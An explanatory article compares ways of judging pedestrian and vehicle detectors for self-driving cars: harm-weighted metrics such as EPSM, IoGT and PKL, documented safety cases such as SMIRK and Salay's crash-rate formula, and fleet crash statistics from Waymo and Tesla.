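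When the detector SSNREG runs at a threshold that gives high ordinary recall, its precision falls sharply. With weighted measures and a 1-metre limit, some thresholds give a recall of at least 0.9 and a precision above 0.8. Many of the errors that lower its ordinary precision involve cars that are far away or heading elsewhere.

### Collision zones and injuries

The weights above are the same for a lorry and a cyclist on the same course. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric, first presented in 2020, that also accounts for the harm a collision would cause. Its danger zones come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz and others published in 2017. RSS defines minimum distances to vehicles ahead, oncoming and alongside.

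For each frame, the program predicts the movement of the car and every labelled object over 1.1 times the car's braking time, which is its speed divided by its deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour and a deceleration of 7 m/s², that is 2.2 seconds. If an object comes within its RSS distance in that time and the detector has missed it, the program marks the miss as safety-critical. It then estimates the impact speed and assigns a factor according to the likely result:

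- 0.9 for almost no effect
- 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries
- 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries
- 0 for a probable death

The lowest factor in the frame multiplies the score. Leaving out tracking, the score is

S = relevance factor × time factor × ½ × [1 − (misses + false alarms)/objects + mean IoU of the hits].

The time factor falls from 1 to 0 as the delay in detecting objects rises from 0.1 seconds to the car's full braking time. The program also reduces the IoU of badly fitting boxes, and reduces it more when the object is near. A box of medium quality keeps half of its IoU if the object is right beside the car and three quarters if it is at the edge of the test range.

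Volk's team illustrates the effect with a street scene from KITTI, an older driving benchmark, in which they raised the vehicles' speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector finds five of the nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. The score is 0 because one of the four missed objects is a cyclist in the danger zone.

The team also scored three image-based detectors on KITTI and on three simulated scenarios.

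| Test | YOLOv3, mAP | Faster R-CNN, mAP | RRC, mAP | YOLOv3, safety | Faster R-CNN, safety | RRC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Country road | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

In all four tests, the detectors rank differently by safety score than by mAP. On the motorway, RRC, a single-stage detector, is last by mAP and first by safety score. The team attributes this to RRC finding the vehicles that mattered. Tight boxes may also explain part of its lead, because IoU carries half the weight in the starting score. A detector that finds one object in a hundred, with an IoU of 0.8 and no false alarms, starts from ½ × (0.01 + 0.80), or about 0.4, before the factors apply. All three motorway scores also fall in the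 metric's lowest band, "insufficient, high risk of fatality", so all three detectors failed. The country road test contained only two objects.

Some of the same researchers later concluded that RSS distances are not the best guide to which objects matter. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replace them with the time to collision and the closest approach. An object's criticality c falls smoothly from 0.99 when a collision is 1 second away to 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds, following 1/(1 + exp(3 × (time − 2.5))). A severity I, also between 0 and 1, comes from statistical models fitted to real crashes. For pedestrians, the probability of serious injury is

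p = 1/(1 + exp(2.9893 − 0.0013 V² − 0.0286 A)),

where V is the car's speed and A is the pedestrian's age. With V in kilometres an hour, a 40-year-old hit at 50 has a probability of 0.80, which the metric converts into a severity of 0.64.

Each missed object receives w = c × I. The object score gives the worst error 16 times the usual weight and the second worst 4 times:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

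If the detector misses that pedestrian, whose criticality c is 1, and finds four other objects with a criticality of 0.5 each, its recall is 0.80 but its object score is about 0.47.

*EPSM* also scores lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane is less dangerous if the vehicle knows where its own lane is. It combines the object and lane scores so that the lower one counts for much more. A perfect object score and a lane score of 0 give 0.13, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary average. A final step lowers the result if a missed object is in a wrongly detected lane and raises it slightly in some safer cases.

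Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated crashes, using simulated detectors with random errors. The mean F1 for objects was 0.974 and the mean combined safety score was 0.552. In one crash where the detector never found a car approaching from the left, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The metric reacted to a dangerous miss, as designed, but the team didn't rank any real detectors, so the test doesn't show whether the metric would change anyone's choice of detector.

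### Measuring how much of the object a box covers

Detectors also make dangerous errors on objects they have found. If a box covers only part of a pedestrian, the planner may treat the uncovered part as free space. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that a box cover the whole object as seen from the car and lie no farther away than the object.

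IoU is a poor measure of how much of an object a predicted box covers. For an object 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a 40-by-70 box inside it has an IoU of 2,800/4,000, or 0.70. A 40-by-143 box that encloses the object has an IoU of 4,000/5,720, also 0.70, even though it covers the whole object and the smaller box misses 30% of it. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) divides the shared area by the area of the labelled box alone, which gives 0.70 for the small box and 1.00 for the large one.

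The full score for an object multiplies three terms:

IoGT in the camera image × min(1, true distance/predicted distance) × IoGT seen from above.

Suppose the rear of a 4.5-metre car is 8 metres ahead and the detector places it at 10 metres. The distance ratio is 0.8 and the box overlaps 2.5 of the car's 4.5 metres, or 0.56, so the score is at most 0.44. A slightly larger box placed 2 metres too near would also lose marks, even though it would meet the written requirement. To save computing time, the formula requires a box that encloses the entire object as seen from above, including the far side.

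Liao and colleagues scored several camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes and found that the more accurate ones were not always safer by this definition. They also added IoGT to the training loss:

loss = λ × (1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ) × the usual loss.

With λ at 0.2, a camera-based detector had a much higher safety score than the standard version and a similar mAP. That experiment used a small subset of nuScenes. A second experiment used simulated car parks with pedestrians.

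IoGT can't replace mAP because it doesn't penalize boxes that are too large. A detector that placed every box directly in front of the car would also meet the safety requirement, but the car would never move. Liao's team therefore recommends using IoGT alongside an accuracy score. IoGT also treats all classes and objects as equally important, so a parked car in a side street counts as much as a pedestrian.

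### Comparing the planned paths

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid choosing weights by hand. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how far the two plans differ. The planner is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the car's future positions. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

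PKL = Σ D(p(position at time t + Δ | labelled objects) ‖ p(position at time t + Δ | detected objects)),

summed over the time steps Δ that the planner looks ahead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, equal to the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a version that looks up to 4 seconds ahead. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and there is no upper limit.

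As a simplified example, suppose the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping before the pedestrian and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the two probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector misses the parked car in the side street, the plan probably stays the same, in which case the divergence is 0.

The planner learned from 1.2 million recorded trajectories of cars in nuScenes. Its weights are therefore implicit, and they reflect how those cars moved. Guo, Caesar and colleagues examined the results in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020). Over 6,008 nuScenes samples, PKL put three detectors in the same order as mAP:

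| Detector | mAP, all samples | PKL, all samples | mAP, car stationary | PKL, car stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MEGVII | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

When the car was stationary, Noah and MEGVII had almost the same PKL despite a 13-point gap in mAP. At the lowest moving speeds, their PKL was eight to ten times higher than when the car was stationary, although mAP barely changed. The two measures also diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night.

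PKL depends on the quality of its planner. The planner in these tests had no information about the car's route, so at an intersection it could not determine whether the car should turn left or right. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes another planner-based metric and reports that it catches serious errors that PKL misses. In one of its scenes, the correct objects lead to gentle braking, with a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of −0.72 m/s³, while the detector's errors lead to a jerk of −76.4 m/s³.

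### Too few distant objects

Weighting errors by harm can only change how much each labelled object counts towards a detector's score. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, asked whether driving datasets contain the objects that matter at motorway speed. Ignoring reaction time, a car with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). For a deceleration of 7 m/s², they calculated about 14 metres from 50 km/h, 55 metres from 100 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h. They then counted the labelled objects more than 93 metres away in front-camera images.

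| Dataset | Pedestrians beyond 93 m | Vehicles beyond 93 m |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 4 |
| ONCE | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 |

Diviš and colleagues attribute the gap to camera resolution, recording conditions and labelling rules that exclude very small objects. Some of these datasets cover only city streets, where distant objects matter less. The official nuScenes test also ignores everything beyond 50 metres. By the same formula, the highest speed from which a car can stop within 50 metres is about 95 kilometres an hour if it reacts instantly, or about 73 if it takes one second to react. A safety-weighted score on nuScenes is therefore little help in judging whether a car could stop for a stationary object on a motorway.

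Diviš's team proposes calculating AP separately for objects beyond each stopping distance and averaging the results. This would reveal when a detector works only at close range, but it requires labelled distant objects.

### Assumptions inside the weights

Defenders of mAP can object that these metrics replace a simple convention with many debatable choices. For example, the stopping distance from 130 kilometres an hour falls from 93 to 65 metres if the tester assumes a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is also possible on a dry road. A one-second reaction time adds 36 metres to either figure.

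Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weights can also go wrong in ordinary traffic. With the same cut-offs and speed as before, if the parked car 80 metres away stands at the kerb of the road ahead, 3 metres from the car's path, κr and the weight are both 0.98. A car 25 metres directly ahead and travelling at the same speed has a weight of only 0.31, because the formula sets κr and κt to 0 when the relative velocity is 0. If that car slows by one kilometre an hour, its weight rises to 1. A driver would watch it in both cases, since it could brake at any moment.

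*EPSM* has a more serious problem at low speeds. Its injury model gives a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 30 kilometres an hour a 34% probability of serious injury. The metric treats any probability below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian and assigns this collision a severity of about 0.27. If a detector misses this pedestrian and nobody else is nearby, its object score is 0.73. The paper labels final scores in that range "good, low risk of bodywork damage". The labels are also inconsistent between metrics, since a score of 0.55 counts as "good" in Volk's metric and "bad" in *EPSM*.

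Supporters can reply that mAP has weights too, since it treats every object in a class as equally important, which is hard to defend in a car's detector. Explicit weights at least let engineers see and dispute the assumptions. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend deriving the cut-offs from the intended use before comparing detectors, which would also stop a developer from searching 1,500 combinations for a favourable one. Lyssenko and others proposed a simpler measure in 2021 that needs fewer assumptions. It reports the greatest distance up to which a detector misses no pedestrian.

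### Disagreement between the metrics

Two metrics that both measure safety should broadly agree. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) used 894 nuScenes samples to compare PKL with an F1 score built from the criticality weights. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 by Pearson's coefficient and 0.32 by Spearman's, which compares only rankings. It was strongest, at nearly 0.6, in scenes with at most four cars where the team had deleted correct detections.

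In one scene, PKL and the criticality-weighted F1 rank two detectors in opposite orders. The test car turns right at an intersection while two cars cross in front of it. One detector, PointPillars, finds both but also reports two nonexistent cars almost directly ahead. PointPillars scores better than its rival SSN on PKL (0.68 against 3.67, where lower is better), while SSN scores better on the weighted F1 (0.96 against 0.69). Deleting SSN's detection of the nearest car worsened its weighted F1 to 0.80, as a safety measure should, but improved its PKL to 3.31.

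Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that PKL and the weighted F1 indicate safety from different perspectives and that engineers should use them together. On average, both metrics worsened as the team added false alarms or deleted detections near the car. PKL reacted more to false alarms and the weighted F1 more to misses. Two of the three researchers had designed the criticality weights, but the PKL result in the intersection scene doesn't depend on their metric. Using both metrics would help engineers find suspicious scenes, but it wouldn't settle which detector to choose when the metrics disagree.

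Data from real crashes could help settle such disagreements, but the evidence so far comes from recorded driving and simulation. *EPSM* uses injury models based on crash data, but Gamerdinger's team did not test whether a low score predicts a real collision. Liao's team says that its requirement has not yet been shown to benefit a complete driving system. Rønnestad's team suggests asking people to judge the same scenes, which would test whether the metrics match drivers' sense of danger, but not whether the metrics or the drivers' judgments predict crashes.

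## The case for a documented safety argument

A detector can score well on both mAP and a harm-weighted metric even if nobody knows whether the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, or what the car will do when the detector fails. Many safety engineers therefore think no score is sufficient and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

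The safety argument for a pedestrian detector starts with the ways the car could hurt someone and derives the detector's requirements from them. The developer must then show that the data match the conditions of use, that the detector meets its requirements on images it was not trained on, and that the system handles unfamiliar inputs safely. Each test score is evidence for a particular claim in the argument.

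### Why ISO 26262 fits learned models poorly

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the car industry's main standard for functional safety. It deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For software, engineers write requirements, trace them to the code, review the code and measure how much of it their tests run.

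This process assumes that someone can write down what the software should do. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixel values so that the definition covers a person in a wheelchair, a person carrying a ladder and a person half hidden by a bus. Training images replace the specification, but they are only examples. Tests have a similar problem. Hoss thinks it is probably impossible to write every condition for safe driving on public roads into the rules for counting hits and misses.

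Code review also reveals little. A small YOLOv5 detector has about 7.5 million learned weights, and the code that multiplies them is the same whether the network finds pedestrians or cats. Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either, because processing a single image runs nearly all of that code.

A detector can also be dangerous without any malfunction. The camera, processor and software may all work as designed while the network gives a pedestrian in a dark coat a confidence score just below the threshold.

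### Newer standards and guidance

Several later documents address these gaps.

| Document | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | hazards that arise without a fault | a search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and an estimate of the remaining risk |
| UL 4600 (2020, third edition 2023) | autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | a safety case for the whole system over its lifetime, with independent assessment |
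| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | safety requirements for the AI component and its data, tests, monitoring in use and an assurance argument |
| AMLAS (2021) | learned components of autonomous systems | a six-stage method that produces 34 pieces of evidence |

ISO 21448 divides dangerous scenarios into known and unknown ones. Engineers test the system in the known scenarios, search for new ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous scenario that nobody has found. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. It leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

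AMLAS, from the University of York, gives more detailed guidance on the learned component. Developers define the scope of the argument, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, and specify and collect the data. They then train the model, verify it on data that had no influence on training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument.

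In 2026, safety cases also became part of international vehicle approval rules. On 24 June, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date they take effect. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185. Countries apply the Global Technical Regulation through their own rule-making, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft.

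Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026). They must also document a safety case for the entire driving task and monitor their vehicles after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer that uses a detector must therefore choose and justify a suitable miss rate.

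### A worked example: SMIRK

Complete safety cases for learned detectors are rarely public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK is a Level 1 system, which means it controls either speed or steering (here, only the brakes) while a human drives. The researchers followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS and released the code and data. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

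SMIRK's operational design domain is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres an hour. People sitting or lying on the road are outside the system's scope.

A radar first detects an object. If the car would hit it within 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector examines the camera image. If the detector finds a pedestrian, one check compares the image with the training data and another rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the result passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

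The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team therefore set a much lower limit for false alarms than for misses.

#### Data and the anomaly check

The data specification has 20 requirements meant to make the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and from all angles, and a labelled box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

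The simulator generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The training data contained three of the simulator's eight human figures: a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. The team reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification, led by engineers from a different company.

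The anomaly check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar objects poorly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004. It turns the check off for objects within 10 metres, where the results were unreliable. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames.

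#### Test results

The table gives the main results on the verification images.

| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

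The first row understates recall because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Counting only images with pedestrians gives 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the check. SMIRK also had to place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, and its slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

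The detector alone produced too many false alarms. The anomaly check, meant to prevent ghost braking, solved this by rejecting every simple shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians. It turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres of the car: 2,546 of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The miss rate for the construction worker rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. The check therefore made the system worse at detecting road workers, who often have to stand in the road.

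Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Its miss rate within 50 metres is 3.2%, below the limit of 7%. But the complete system has more than one miss in 2.3% of five-frame sequences, which is within the 3% limit used in the team's results table but above the 1% limit in the written requirement.

The team also ran the complete system in the simulator. Six factors, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, gave 2,430 possible combinations, and the team chose 25 that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame in all 25 tests, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car barely slowed from 16 metres a second. A better detector would not have prevented either collision.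 SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

These results are weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real roads. The simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the detector had very few objects to confuse with pedestrians. The false-alarm rate of 0.015% doesn't show how SMIRK would respond to a postbox, a statue or a person on an advertising poster.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

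SMIRK's requirement of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable number of collisions, though the team checked the figure in simulation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in earlier safety cases. One template limited the vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles and stated that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but did not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

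Salay's team calculates an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by the detector. For each dangerous scenario, they multiply three quantities:

probability of the scenario × probability of a dangerous series of misses × probability that such a series causes a crash.

They add the results for all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios that nobody has listed.

Their example is a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres an hour, with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. In the worst case, a gap in braking of 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, makes a collision unavoidable. The tracker follows an object until the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

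If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses is

P = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The team measured p on lidar scans from KITTI, with crowded scenes separate, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for sampling error.

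| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total. Weighting the two probabilities by frequency gives about 0.0001, or one dangerous series of misses in 10,000 approaches. The team cautiously assumes that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres and that every dangerous series causes a crash. This gives an upper limit of one crash per 5,000 kilometres from this scenario alone, far too high to justify using the car.

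The calculation shows that crowded scenes are what to work on next. They account for 89% of the total, although their measured miss rate was lower than that of ordinary scenes. Their upper limit is high because it is based on three misses in only 67 frames. Testing more crowded scenes might lower the estimated crash rate considerably without any change to the detector.

The same formula can turn a vehicle-level target into a detection requirement. Suppose the target allows at most one crash per million kilometres in this scenario. With a stopped car every 500 metres, that permits one dangerous series of misses in 2 million approaches, so the per-frame miss rate can be at most about 5.1%. If the tracker lost objects after four misses instead of nine, nine misses would be enough to cause a crash, and the limit would drop to about 1.8%. The detector's requirement therefore depends on the rest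 of the car and may need to change when another component does.

The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose that for one stopped car in 1,000, the detector misses the car in every frame. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the per-frame miss rate, but it would cause a crash every 500 kilometres, ten times the rate the team estimated. A safety case therefore also needs evidence about which objects the detector misses repeatedly.

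### Arguments written to persuade

One objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved, and can choose favourable evidence, relax a limit or report an average that hides a problem. SMIRK's safety case includes a 3% limit where the written requirement allows 1%, and its log of erroneous behaviour covers hidden pedestrians and distant children but not the construction worker. Both problems may be unintentional, but they make the system look better than the evidence justifies.

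Supporters might reply that outsiders can find these problems because the team published its requirements, data and detailed results. A single mAP figure would have hidden them. This reply is less convincing for commercial systems, whose safety cases are often confidential. Even in the SMIRK project, companies were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information about which partner contributed what.

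Some methods make a safety case less dependent on its authors' judgement. Salay's team connects the claims mathematically, so that only the evidence at the bottom requires judgement. They also describe an approach by Bloomfield and others, in which assessors look for facts that would defeat each claim. An assessor using it on SMIRK could ask which kinds of pedestrian the anomaly check rejects most often.

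### Targets that are hard to justify

Critics can also object that the numbers in a safety case look more exact than they are. The numbers depend on how the tester counts errors, and Hoss points out that even a correct detection can be unsafe if the system estimates the object's speed wrongly. The list of scenarios may be incomplete too. Salay's team suggests using an American list that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but those crashes involved human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

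Supporters of safety cases reply that every decision to release a car involves such assumptions, and a safety case at least records them for others to check. This is a good reason to write one, but the assumptions may still be wrong. The car's performance on the road can test them, although serious crashes are so rare that this takes a great deal of driving.

### End-to-end driving networks

Some newer driving systems use a single network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Such a network may never produce a list of objects, in which case there would be no boxes to match with labels and no miss rate to put into Salay's formula.

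Tesla refers to its "end-to-end driving network" in a November 2026 post, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces along with the new version's release notes. According to the notes, this version replaces the "explicit model signals" behind the driver's display with a single generated view. This change to the display doesn't prove that the driving network has no internal object outputs. In the notes, Tesla claims better detection of road signs, small animals and debris but gives no detection rates. It also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions without explaining how it measured this.

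One response is to make the safety argument about the whole vehicle. The new UN rules allow this because they require a safety case for the driving task, whether or not the car has a separate detector. Gardner (2026) calls them technology-neutral in *UN automated driving regulation*. The rules do not cover driver assistance such as Tesla's supervised system. Much of Salay's analysis would still apply to an end-to-end network, because engineers can list dangerous scenarios and estimate how often they occur. They would then test whether the car brakes for a stopped vehicle instead of counting missed bounding boxes.

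But whole-vehicle tests provide much less data. A few minutes of recorded driving contain thousands of frames in which a detector can miss something, whereas failures to brake are rare, and measuring how often they happen may take a very large number of test drives. Failures are also harder to trace to their cause when the network has no intermediate outputs.

Developers can recover some of this information by training an end-to-end network to also output a list of objects. They could then measure its misses as they would for an ordinary detector. They would also have to show that the driving output uses the same information, since a network could correctly list a pedestrian and still plan a path that would hit them.

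## The case for judging detectors by results in use

A fourth view is that the best evidence of safety is how often people get hurt when the whole system operates. On this view, an excellent mAP is neither necessary nor sufficient, and a detector that misses parked cars in every tenth frame is good enough if the rest of the car compensates. Doctors test detection software in clinical trials for the same reason. Crash counts can also be used to judge end-to-end networks, and they include crashes caused by dangers that nobody thought to list in a safety case. The main difficulty is that serious crashes are rare.

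### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

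*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The table gives the report's results for three goals, all at 95% confidence.

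| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that a fleet 20% safer than this really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

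The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of proving its advantage.

A clean record over a small mileage is limited evidence of safety. In July 2026, Tesla cited such a record for its driverless taxis over 380,000 miles, as Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the human rate in the table, that distance would produce 0.3 reported injuries on average, so ordinary drivers would also have had no injuries about three times in four.

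By 18 October the fleet had driven 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries and no airbag deployments, according to the Russian-language article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 9 injuries and 4 airbag crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about a third of the human rate for injuries and three quarters for airbag crashes. But the upper limit for deaths is still nearly 90 times the human rate.

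### Why video frames are not separate trials

A few days of driving at ten frames a second might seem to provide enough trials. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 99% of frames and its misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so misses tend to come in runs. This was also the weak point of Salay's crash calculation. Suppose that after one miss the detector has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian in the next frame. Its overall recall can still be 99%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 150.

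The number of independent trials is therefore closer to the number of different pedestrians than to the number of frames. To show that a detector entirely misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, a tester would need about 3 million encounters without such a failure, in the mix of light, weather and clothing the car will meet.

### Waymo's driverless miles

The most extensive fleet evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of who was at fault.

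The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Both the Waymo and human rates count crashed vehicles per mile. Counting collisions instead would nearly halve the human rate, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

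| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Errors in that rate could matter more. Without the allowance for unreported injuries, for example, the reduction in the last row would be about 74%. The count of serious crashes may also be slightly low, since Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction in serious crashes to 90%.

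The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. These results are the most relevant to detection, because a car that often overlooked pedestrians or crossing traffic would be unlikely to achieve them. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

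Waymo's researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, with results for the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers would have had. The later totals use the same method on almost five times the mileage.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on Waymo's crash reports, because the people making them have a strong reason to report the damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars, so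 the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The three researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two had to agree on each judgment. They considered 22% reportable or possibly reportable.

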